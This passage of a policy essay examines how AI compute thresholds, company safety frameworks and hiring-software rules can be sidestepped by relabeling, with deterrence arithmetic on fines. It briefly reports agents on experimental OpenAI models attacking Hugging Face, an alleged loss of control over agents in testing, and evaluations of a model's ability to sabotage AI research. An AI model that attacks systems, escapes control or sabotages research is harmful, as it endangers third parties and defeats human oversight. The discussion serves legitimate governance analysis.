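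Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, usually comes after the main training run. Its compute counts towards the total in both the EU and California, but it can improve some abilities a lot with relatively few operations. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, which greatly improved the model's reasoning. If the 70-billion-parameter model used the same share, its total would rise from 6.3 to 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, still below the EU threshold.

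The simple formula can also miss much of the computation in reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, and training on that move took only about 10<sup>11</sup>, so counting only parameter updates would have left out more than 99% of the computation. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data should cover most of this, if developers apply it to self-play and don't just multiply parameters by tokens.

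Computation at the time of use doesn't count toward training thresholds. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce a hundred answers and pick the best one, to solve problems it would fail on the first attempt. Erben and colleagues consider this computation outside the thresholds' scope because it happens downstream, often at another company. That is a sensible limit on what a developer can report in advance, but two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do for a user with a large budget.

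Companies can also divide the training among themselves. The European Commission normally regards a company that modifies somebody else's model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances. The rule protects thousands of small companies that adapt existing models, but it doesn't combine the compute used by different companies. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and company B independently adds 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total of 1.19 × 10<sup>25</sup> is above the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but A stopped below the threshold and B added less than a third of A's compute. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a company could add more compute than the EU threshold without becoming a provider.

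The one-third rule is only a guide, and the actual test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. If B works on A's behalf, any training B does counts as A's.

California's law has a similar gap. A model's total computing power includes the original training run and later modifications, but a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the limit. If two unrelated companies each contribute 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the result could be a frontier model without a frontier developer. A court might read the definition differently to avoid that outcome.

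### Avoidance or ordinary progress

None of these techniques is suspicious in itself. Developers were distilling models years before any law used operation counts as a threshold, because small models are cheaper to run. Yew and colleagues describe a similar case from farming. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. But breeders had already been irradiating seeds for decades, so the method alone didn't show that a producer was avoiding the rules.

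Documented cases of deliberate avoidance are hard to find. Yew and colleagues list staying under the training limit as a hypothesis but give no example of a company doing it. Erben and colleagues considered whether developers might hide operations by combining one large model with several slightly smaller ones, and saw no evidence that this would become common. They did warn that any definition of compute rewards designs that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting", although they also describe compute as resistant to circumvention. Both claims can be true if careful accounting lets developers reduce their counted compute by a factor of two or three but not by a factor of a hundred.

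Researchers could look for avoidance by checking whether unusually many models fall just below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. If developers planned around the threshold, there should be more models at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> than at 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. However, most public figures are outside estimates, and a 1.4-fold error would blur the pattern. Even a clear cluster would include models whose developers stopped training early and accepted weaker performance, which is not strategic relabeling because the risk falls too. An internal plan to move training into an excluded category while keeping the expected capability the same would be stronger evidence.

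### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate compute well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

The provider can argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results or forecasts, since the case depends mainly on whether the model matches the most advanced ones. That standard rises as newer models appear. A provider with a model of Llama 3.1's size would have had a weak case in 2024 but could have a decent one now. Safeguards don't help the provider's case, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

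The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, so a provider can't delay them with a weak rebuttal. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The procedure gives providers a reason to choose tests on which their model looks weak, as Yew and colleagues predicted. But providers usually want to show customers strong results, and the Commission can compare those with the results it receives.

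The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. In principle, this power closes most of the gaps described above, including those created by distillation and by heavy computation when a model is used.

Staying below the threshold still delays a provider's duties. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, whereas a provider above the threshold has them as soon as its model crosses. The Commission also has to notice the model without a notification from the provider. Six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. A provider that crosses the threshold without notifying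 the Commission is worse off, because the Commission can designate its model, backdate the duties to the crossing, and fine the provider.

### Is compute still a useful proxy?

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made a prominent case against compute thresholds in 2024. As Erben and colleagues summarise it, Hooker argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, that neither the 10<sup>25</sup> nor the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold has a clear scientific justification, and that fixed limits soon go out of date. Hooker also objected that the rules did not explain how to count operations in modern designs and ignored data quality and other sources of capability.

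The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter, selecting models for closer examination without deciding what safeguards they need. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, apply this idea to the EU. They would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and rely on designation to cover smaller models that are dangerous.

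The filter argument answers Hooker's point about arbitrary numbers fairly well, because a filter needs to select a manageable group and providers of harmless models can rebut the presumption. The EU has also answered part of the complaint about counting, since its guidelines now cover synthetic data, merged models and distillation. The filter argument is weaker against the point about small models, because a filter can miss small models that are dangerous.

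The evidence is mixed on how well training compute indicates a model's abilities. Erben and colleagues report that models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on a test of school mathematics. With good synthetic data and about 2% more compute, a model with only 1.3 billion parameters rose from 45% to 68%. But small models of this kind seem to lack the flexibility to reason across many subjects, and the AI Act's rules on systemic risk are aimed at broadly capable models. More compute also improves average performance across many tasks much more predictably than it improves performance on any single task. A regulator worried about one ability, such as help with biological weapons, therefore has more reason to distrust compute as a proxy than a regulator that wants to identify the most advanced models overall.

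Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a regulator that wants to cover a fixed level of danger has to lower the threshold. If it has limited staff and wants to cover only the most advanced models, it has to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues chose the second aim and recommended raising the EU threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with reviews twice a year. Llama 3.1 would then no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though the model itself hadn't changed. They argue that previous-generation models probably don't pose systemic risks and that society can adapt to a known capability. That seems plausible for many uses, but less so for any ability that lets one person do great harm.

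The European Commission has been slow to decide whether to update the threshold. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Having to examine more models above the threshold leaves the AI Office less time to look for capable ones below it.

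## How do AI companies decide that a model falls below their own safety thresholds?

Training compute is a poor guide to whether a model has a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for such abilities and call for testing models against them. But each company writes its own thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether its model has reached a threshold, so wording can affect the result at several points.

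### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Under most frameworks, the company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold, tests its models, decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and then applies safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or stronger protection against theft. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 have rules on accountability and on updating the policy. Nine address how often to test, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven address elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Weak or selective testing can lead a company to place a model below a threshold the model has reached, even when the threshold is well written.

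OpenAI's handling of cyberattack risk shows how much judgement these steps involve. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability and sets two levels, High and Critical, that trigger safeguards. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a public document on a coding model's tests and safeguards, defines High in cybersecurity as removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

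No test directly measures whether a model falls below a safety threshold. OpenAI found that past incidents that caused severe harm had each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a benchmark for each skill and treats success on all three as necessary but not sufficient for a model to reach its High threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group and its leadership then weigh the results with other evidence.

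Either of two abilities meets the definition, but a model must show three skills before OpenAI considers it a candidate. Past attackers may have needed all three, but a person using a model can supply the skill it lacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a discussion forum, makes the related objection that AI might greatly help human attackers before it automates anything.

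The margins can also be small. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on the benchmark for consistency, and OpenAI decided it was not consistent enough for a High rating. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, received that rating with a score of 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved 12 of 15 simulated network attack scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, so its higher rating did not depend on those three attempts alone.

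### Three frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one automated research. The lower weapons threshold covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential.

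The companies set very different thresholds for AI research capability. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it is equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automation. A model equivalent to one capable engineer could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold and fall well below Anthropic's.

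Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) refined in September 2025 to identify the threats that warrant the strictest measures. The company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

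| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Levels | Four thresholds | High and Critical, in three areas | Critical levels, plus tracked levels in some areas |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, with the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Doubt | Depends on the threshold | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out | Applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level |

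OpenAI's version is the oldest, but the company confirmed in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The entry on Google's governance body relies on a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

An Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, also makes judgement calls about what the policy means. The written policy gives outsiders a larger role than the other two companies' policies do. If a model crosses the automated research threshold and Anthropic removes important information from the public version of its risk report, an outside reviewer must see a fuller version and publish comments. But this requirement applies only if Anthropic first concludes that the model has crossed the threshold.

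### Thresholds that move

A company can also keep a model below a threshold by changing the threshold. In March 2025, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. In February 2026, the company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of the policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

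The main duty attached to the old threshold remains, although the change looks like a way to avoid it. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The company had already promised to write that explanation for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months.

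The rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The change gives Anthropic less reason to find that a model is below a threshold, because crossing one now has less serious consequences for the company, but it also means that the threshold protects the public less.

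In July 2026, Anthropic revised the remaining research threshold again. "Dramatic acceleration" now requires AI capabilities to improve at both double the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a 3-fold increase in compute and a 3-fold improvement in algorithms, or 9-fold progress overall. Doubling the rate would bring two years of such progress in one year, or 81-fold progress.

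The revision excludes the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress without AI would have fallen to 3-fold a year, and AI tools keep it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate, since two 3-fold years make 9-fold progress, but the overall pace is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue at the same pace, while the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, but it also means that AI can do a great deal of a company's research without triggering the threshold.

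Anthropic soon came close to the revised threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

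In November, Anthropic gave two different answers about the same threshold within two days. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, it disclosed its determination that "we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole. But somebody who read only the system card would have concluded that Anthropic was still below the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

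Companies can also stop tracking a whole category of risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's 2025 revision counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet all five criteria and removed it from the tracked categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. The earlier framework's Critical level had covered a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest, and Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should still track the risk even if society also needs to act on it.

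### "Not frontier", "experimental" and "internal"

How a company labels a release can determine whether outsiders see the test results. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". This reasoning has some merit, since a model weaker than others the company has already tested is unlikely to cross a threshold that none of them crossed, and a full report on every minor update would mean a lot of paperwork. But outsiders need the report to check that the model is weaker, and OpenAI alone decided that it didn't need one.

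Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring before publishing its model card, a similar document, and explained that the release was experimental. People outside Google could already use the model, so any dangerous ability would have been available to them, although a trial period does help a company find problems before a wider release. Missing or late documents in these two cases do not show that either company skipped its safety tests or that either model had crossed a threshold.

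These labels matter less under some current rules. California's SB 53 defines frontier models by training compute, so a company cannot take a model out of that category by ranking it below its best one. Anthropic's policy requires a risk analysis when the company publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, with no exception for previews, though the company decides what counts as significant. But ConductAtlas reports that Google's governance body must approve a safety case before a model is "broadly deployed", so Google could argue that an experimental release is not broad.

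Internal use is harder to see from outside. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has covered. At a minimum, its regular risk reports must include models that it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A model that does most of the same research while people approve each step would not automatically qualify, so presenting a model as advisory could also affect whether the reports must include it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its coverage of unreleased models and assesses a system that the company calls only "Model 2".

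The danger of leaving internal models out of safety frameworks became clear in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" during experiments and training. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. No court has ruled on the claims. Companies have good reasons to test models without safeguards, since a model that refuses dangerous tasks won't show whether it can do them. But a framework that mainly controls releases would not have stopped these agents, because OpenAI had never released them.

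### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied its cyber safeguards, including monitoring of users' requests.

OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating had triggered this requirement and that OpenAI seemed to have released the model without meeting it.

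OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards are necessary only if High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model. The Midas Project answered that an older, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous.

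The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a mean score of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that this could weaken safety arguments based on what models are unable to do. But Apollo's tasks were short, and another evaluator, Irregular, found the model solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage cyber scenarios.

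OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to cause harm on its own. But the company handled uncertainty inconsistently. It applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out High cyber ability. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet it accepted indirect tests as enough to omit safeguards in that case. Under the standard it used for cyber ability, it would have had to rule out long-range autonomy before omitting them.

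This choice matters more when a threshold requires two abilities together. Suppose a company thinks there is a 70% chance that its model has each ability, and that the two are independent. The chance that the model has both is then 49%. If the company asks whether the model is more likely than not to meet the combined threshold, it can answer no, even though it would answer yes for each ability separately. The two abilities are probably correlated, which would raise the chance of both above 49%.

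The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the complaint. The state's later lawsuit is about the July attack and similar incidents.

### When doubt counts as crossing

Anthropic faced a similar doubt in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards, a package of measures against model theft and misuse for weapons, without having established that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Since October 2024, its policy had required it to make the case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. If it couldn't, doubt alone was a reason for stronger safeguards.

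Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the safeguards slightly. It dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, not from the few employees who might be able to steal one.

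A precautionary rule changes what a company gains by leaving it unresolved whether its model is above a safety threshold. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million, a reliable test costs $1 million, and the company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is above the threshold.

| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only if the company establishes that the model crossed | $0 | $4 million |
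| Safeguards unless the company can rule crossing out | $10 million | $4 million |

Testing costs the company an average of $4 million under both rules, $1 million for the test itself plus a 30% chance of paying $10 million for safeguards. Without a precautionary rule, the company can avoid this cost by not testing. With one, it has a reason to test unless it is already at least 90% sure that the model is above the line, in which case it might as well apply the safeguards.

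This rule only works if ruling out a capability requires good evidence. A company that sets its own standard of evidence can run a superficial test and conclude that its model lacks the capability. The rule also gives the company little reason to keep testing once safeguards are in place, so it may not learn how far above the threshold its model is.

Companies do not apply the rule consistently. Anthropic's current sabotage threshold applies as soon as it is "plausible" that a system could do irreversible damage, while its automated research threshold applies only "if we determine" that the model or the pace of progress meets the conditions. OpenAI announced stronger biology safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold. In a later post on critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI wrote that it was applying the same principle to models like Astra.

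### When a framework becomes a legal duty

Until 2026, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked its reputation. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the website TensorFeed. The law lets companies decide most of what goes into their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that it requires little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

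A law like this could encourage companies to set vaguer thresholds. If a company promises to apply a safeguard once a model scores 90% on a named test, anyone with the results can prove a violation. But a company that promises to act when a model "significantly" helps attackers can nearly always defend its decision. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's defence relied partly on an ambiguity that it acknowledged.

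The record so far is mixed. Anthropic now asks for "a strong argument" that risks are low instead of listing the safeguards each future level needs, and it accepts that developers may disagree widely about what makes a risk assessment good. But it began replacing fixed tests with broader requirements in October 2024, before SB 53 existed. Its threshold for automated research has since become more precise and now includes a cost limit and a worked example of doubling. Researchers also sometimes have good reasons to avoid precise numbers, since a test that seems hard one year may be easy the next.

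Companies can also limit what the law covers by writing a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. This could help a company argue that only the compliance document is binding, although the ban on misleading statements might still apply to what the company says elsewhere.

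Legal requirements can also add risks to a company's safety framework. OpenAI's compliance document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion category the company stopped tracking in 2025.

California may also be able to hold companies to their safety promises under older laws. Its complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. If that argument succeeds, a company would gain much less protection by moving a promise from a legally required framework to a blog post.

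## How can a threshold be written so that relabeling gains little?

A firm gains from relabeling when the new description costs little, saves a lot and rarely gets the firm into trouble. Whoever drafts a threshold can influence all three factors, but most choices that hinder a dishonest vendor also burden firms with harmless products.

### What the threshold tests

A threshold can depend on a system's stated purpose or on what the system does. The stated purpose is convenient for planning because the provider knows it before the first sale, but it is also the easiest thing to change. A rule on hiring software could instead apply to any program that gives recruiters a score, ranking or recommendation for an individual applicant, so a vendor could not avoid it by renaming the scores "match insights".

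But the same function can be riskier in one setting than in another. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of German start-ups, gives the example of software that predicts when machines will need maintenance, which may be lower-risk in a factory but high-risk in critical infrastructure, such as a wind turbine. Shift-planning software might be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. A functional test therefore has to name a setting and sometimes the input data, and the setting usually depends on the provider's stated purpose. A reasonable compromise is to use the purpose to identify the area and the function to decide whether a system in that area is high-risk, roughly as the AI Act does by combining Annex III with its exemption.

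A drafter could also ask what would happen if the output were wrong and nobody noticed. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), gives the example of a program that analyses an asylum seeker's language to help establish their country of origin. A provider might call this preparatory, but an uncorrected mistake could endanger the person's right to asylum. The same test would cover the CV extractor that misses foreign degrees. It would also cover a calendar program that loses an interview invitation, so the drafter would have to add that the harm must be serious or likely, and firms would then argue about those words.

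### Several criteria, numbers and standards

A threshold is harder to avoid when its criteria are joined by "or" rather than "and". California's heaviest duties for model developers apply only to those with both high training compute and revenue above $500 million, so a company can avoid them by staying below either figure. If a law covers hiring programs that score, rank, hide or recommend applicants, a vendor has to remove all four functions to avoid it. However, a long list also covers some products by accident, such as a program that hides duplicate applications.

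An exemption that joins its conditions with "or" helps the vendor, who needs to meet only one of them, as with the four conditions in Article 6(3). The bar on profiling limits this advantage because it applies whichever condition the vendor chooses.

A fixed number is easy to apply and lets firms plan, but it also lets them aim just below it. In New York City, an employer may be able to avoid the hiring law by lowering a score's weight from 40% to 30%. A standard such as "materially influence" has no exact cutoff, but people interpret it differently. FRA found that respondents sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. Some thought their system was not high-risk because a person could override it, and one gave the irrelevant reason that it processed no personal data. The findings come from 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union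 Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment*. The interviews took place before the European Commission published its draft guidelines, so people may agree more now. But a vendor can still choose the interpretation of a vague standard that suits it, without having to lie.

Drafters can combine a numerical threshold with a broader standard by having the number create a presumption that a firm or an authority can challenge under that standard. The EU uses training compute this way, as a first filter for general-purpose models. This reduces the gain from stopping just below the number, but only if the authority has enough staff to examine models below it.

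### Who has to make the case

A law can treat a system as exempt unless someone shows that it is covered, or as covered unless its provider claims an exemption. New York City's hiring law works the first way, so an employer that considers itself outside the law doesn't have to file anything. If every employer had to register its hiring tools and claim any exemption, failing to register a tool would itself be a breach.

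Under the AI Act, a provider that claims the exemption for a listed use must register the system and summarise its reasons. FRA points out that in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the entries are not public and providers do not have to register which condition they rely on or why. The missing information matters more in these areas than it would in recruitment, because the people affected are often badly placed to complain.

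Covering systems by default creates paperwork for makers of minor tools. It also misses vendors that claim their products are ordinary software or unrelated to hiring, because these vendors register nothing.

Judging components together, as the European Commission proposes, prevents a vendor from splitting a ranking program into exempt parts. When the parts come from different vendors, a drafter could put the duties on whoever connects them. In recruitment, however, that may be an employer that knows less about the software than the vendors do.

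### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose complying with the rules costs a vendor €400,000, and authorities detect 5% of false labels. If the vendor keeps its savings when caught and cares only about money, a fine removes the gain when

*q* × *F* > *S*

where *q* is the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *S* the saving. The fine must therefore exceed €8 million. If the law instead raises duties in four steps of €100,000 each, a label that is one step too low saves €100,000, and the fine needs to exceed only €2 million.

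| Situation | Saving | Chance of detection | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | €400,000 | 5% | €8 million |
| Four steps, label one step too low | €100,000 | 5% | €2 million |
| Four steps, label four steps too low | €400,000 | 5% | €8 million |
| One large step, better detection | €400,000 | 25% | €1.6 million |

Graded duties thus make small misstatements less attractive but do not by themselves discourage large ones. Large misstatements are probably easier to detect, however, and if authorities detected 20% of labels that were four steps too low, a €2 million fine would be enough to deter those too. The drawback of graded duties is that authorities have to enforce four thresholds, and more products will be close to one of them.

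A detection rate of 5% is close to New York City's record. The city found only one potential breach where state auditors found 17, or about 6%, and an employer it never reviewed ran even less risk. According to DLA Piper, the auditors blamed inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints, so better procedures might raise the rate without a change in the law.

Regulators often cannot impose fines of €8 million. Article 99 of the AI Act limits fines for breaches of a provider's high-risk duties to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms. A hiring vendor with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000, which is less than it saved.

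The calculation assumes that the vendor keeps its savings after detection, but authorities can also order it to comply, as the European Commission notes. If the vendor then has to spend the full €400,000 to comply, it gains €400,000 when undetected and loses only the fine when caught. The fine needed falls slightly, to €7.6 million. With the fine capped at €150,000, authorities would have to catch about 73% of false labels to remove the gain.

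The calculation also leaves out reputation. If exposure would cost the vendor €1 million in lost sales, the fine could be €1 million lower. Lawsuits from rejected applicants would have a similar effect. But customers may never hear about a quiet correction, so a drafter who wants to rely on reputation should require authorities to publish their findings.

A bigger omission is honest error, because the formula treats every wrong label as a calculated choice. FRA's interviews suggest that many wrong labels would be honest mistakes, and an €8 million fine for one could bankrupt a small firm. The European Commission describes penalties for providers that misclassify a system to circumvent the rules. This protects honest firms, but authorities then have to prove that the provider meant to circumvent the rules. If they can prove this in only half of the cases they detect, the effective detection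 rate falls to 2.5% and the necessary fine doubles to €16 million.

### The case for narrow coverage

A drafter could try to prevent relabeling by covering nearly every AI system. The added burden would depend partly on how many systems are already high-risk or hard to classify, and estimates of that number vary a lot.

In the largest study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe used a language model and human review to classify 628 German AI start-ups. It could not classify 69 of them (11%) from public information. It considered 25.4% of the other 559 high-risk, whereas the European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

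That comparison exaggerates the difference. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted a start-up as high-risk if any of its uses was. The 628 start-ups had 2,451 uses, or about four each. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, high-risk uses would be roughly 6% of the total, within the Commission's range. If all of their uses were high-risk, the share would be around 25%.

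An earlier study from March 2023, appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, classified 18% of 106 systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide on 40%. The fall from 40% to 11% does not show that the law has become clearer, because the earlier study used drafts of the Act and, according to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, mostly industrial systems. The two studies show how uncertain the outer boundary of the high-risk category is, but not how many vendors could avoid that category through the Article 6(3) exemption, which neither study considered.

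The cost to small firms is the most concrete argument for narrow coverage. Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm of 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product. The median start-up in each of the institute's risk groups had raised between about €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total, so compliance could take 9% to 22% of all the money a typical start-up had raised. The institute is not a neutral party, although that doesn't affect the arithmetic. It recommends delaying the rules, and Bavaria's digital ministry funded the study through a programme that helps firms comply with the Act.

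Broad coverage can also make false labels harder to find. Suppose an authority can check 50 exemption claims a year. If 100 vendors each file one, each faces a 50% chance of a check, and the fine must be just over €800,000 to outweigh a €400,000 gain from a false label, assuming a check always reveals one. If a broader law requires 900 makers of calendar tools and spelling checkers to file too, the chance falls to 5% and the necessary fine rises to just over €8 million. The authority can partly offset this by checking suspicious claims first, but vendors can avoid suspicion by making their systems sound routine.

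A broad threshold also weakens the incentive to make a product safer. If the law covers any program that assists a recruiter, a vendor that removes its scores and keeps only the format converter still has the same duties, so it has little reason to drop a feature that customers probably like. Under a narrower rule, removing the scores would save money. This is the strongest reason for some kind of exemption, since a law can reward honest redesign only if it has a category for the redesigned product.

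Some customers may stop using covered tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that New York City's law led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools even though the city had brought no enforcement actions. That is a loss if the tools were better than the recruiters who replaced them, and a benefit if the tools would have failed an audit.

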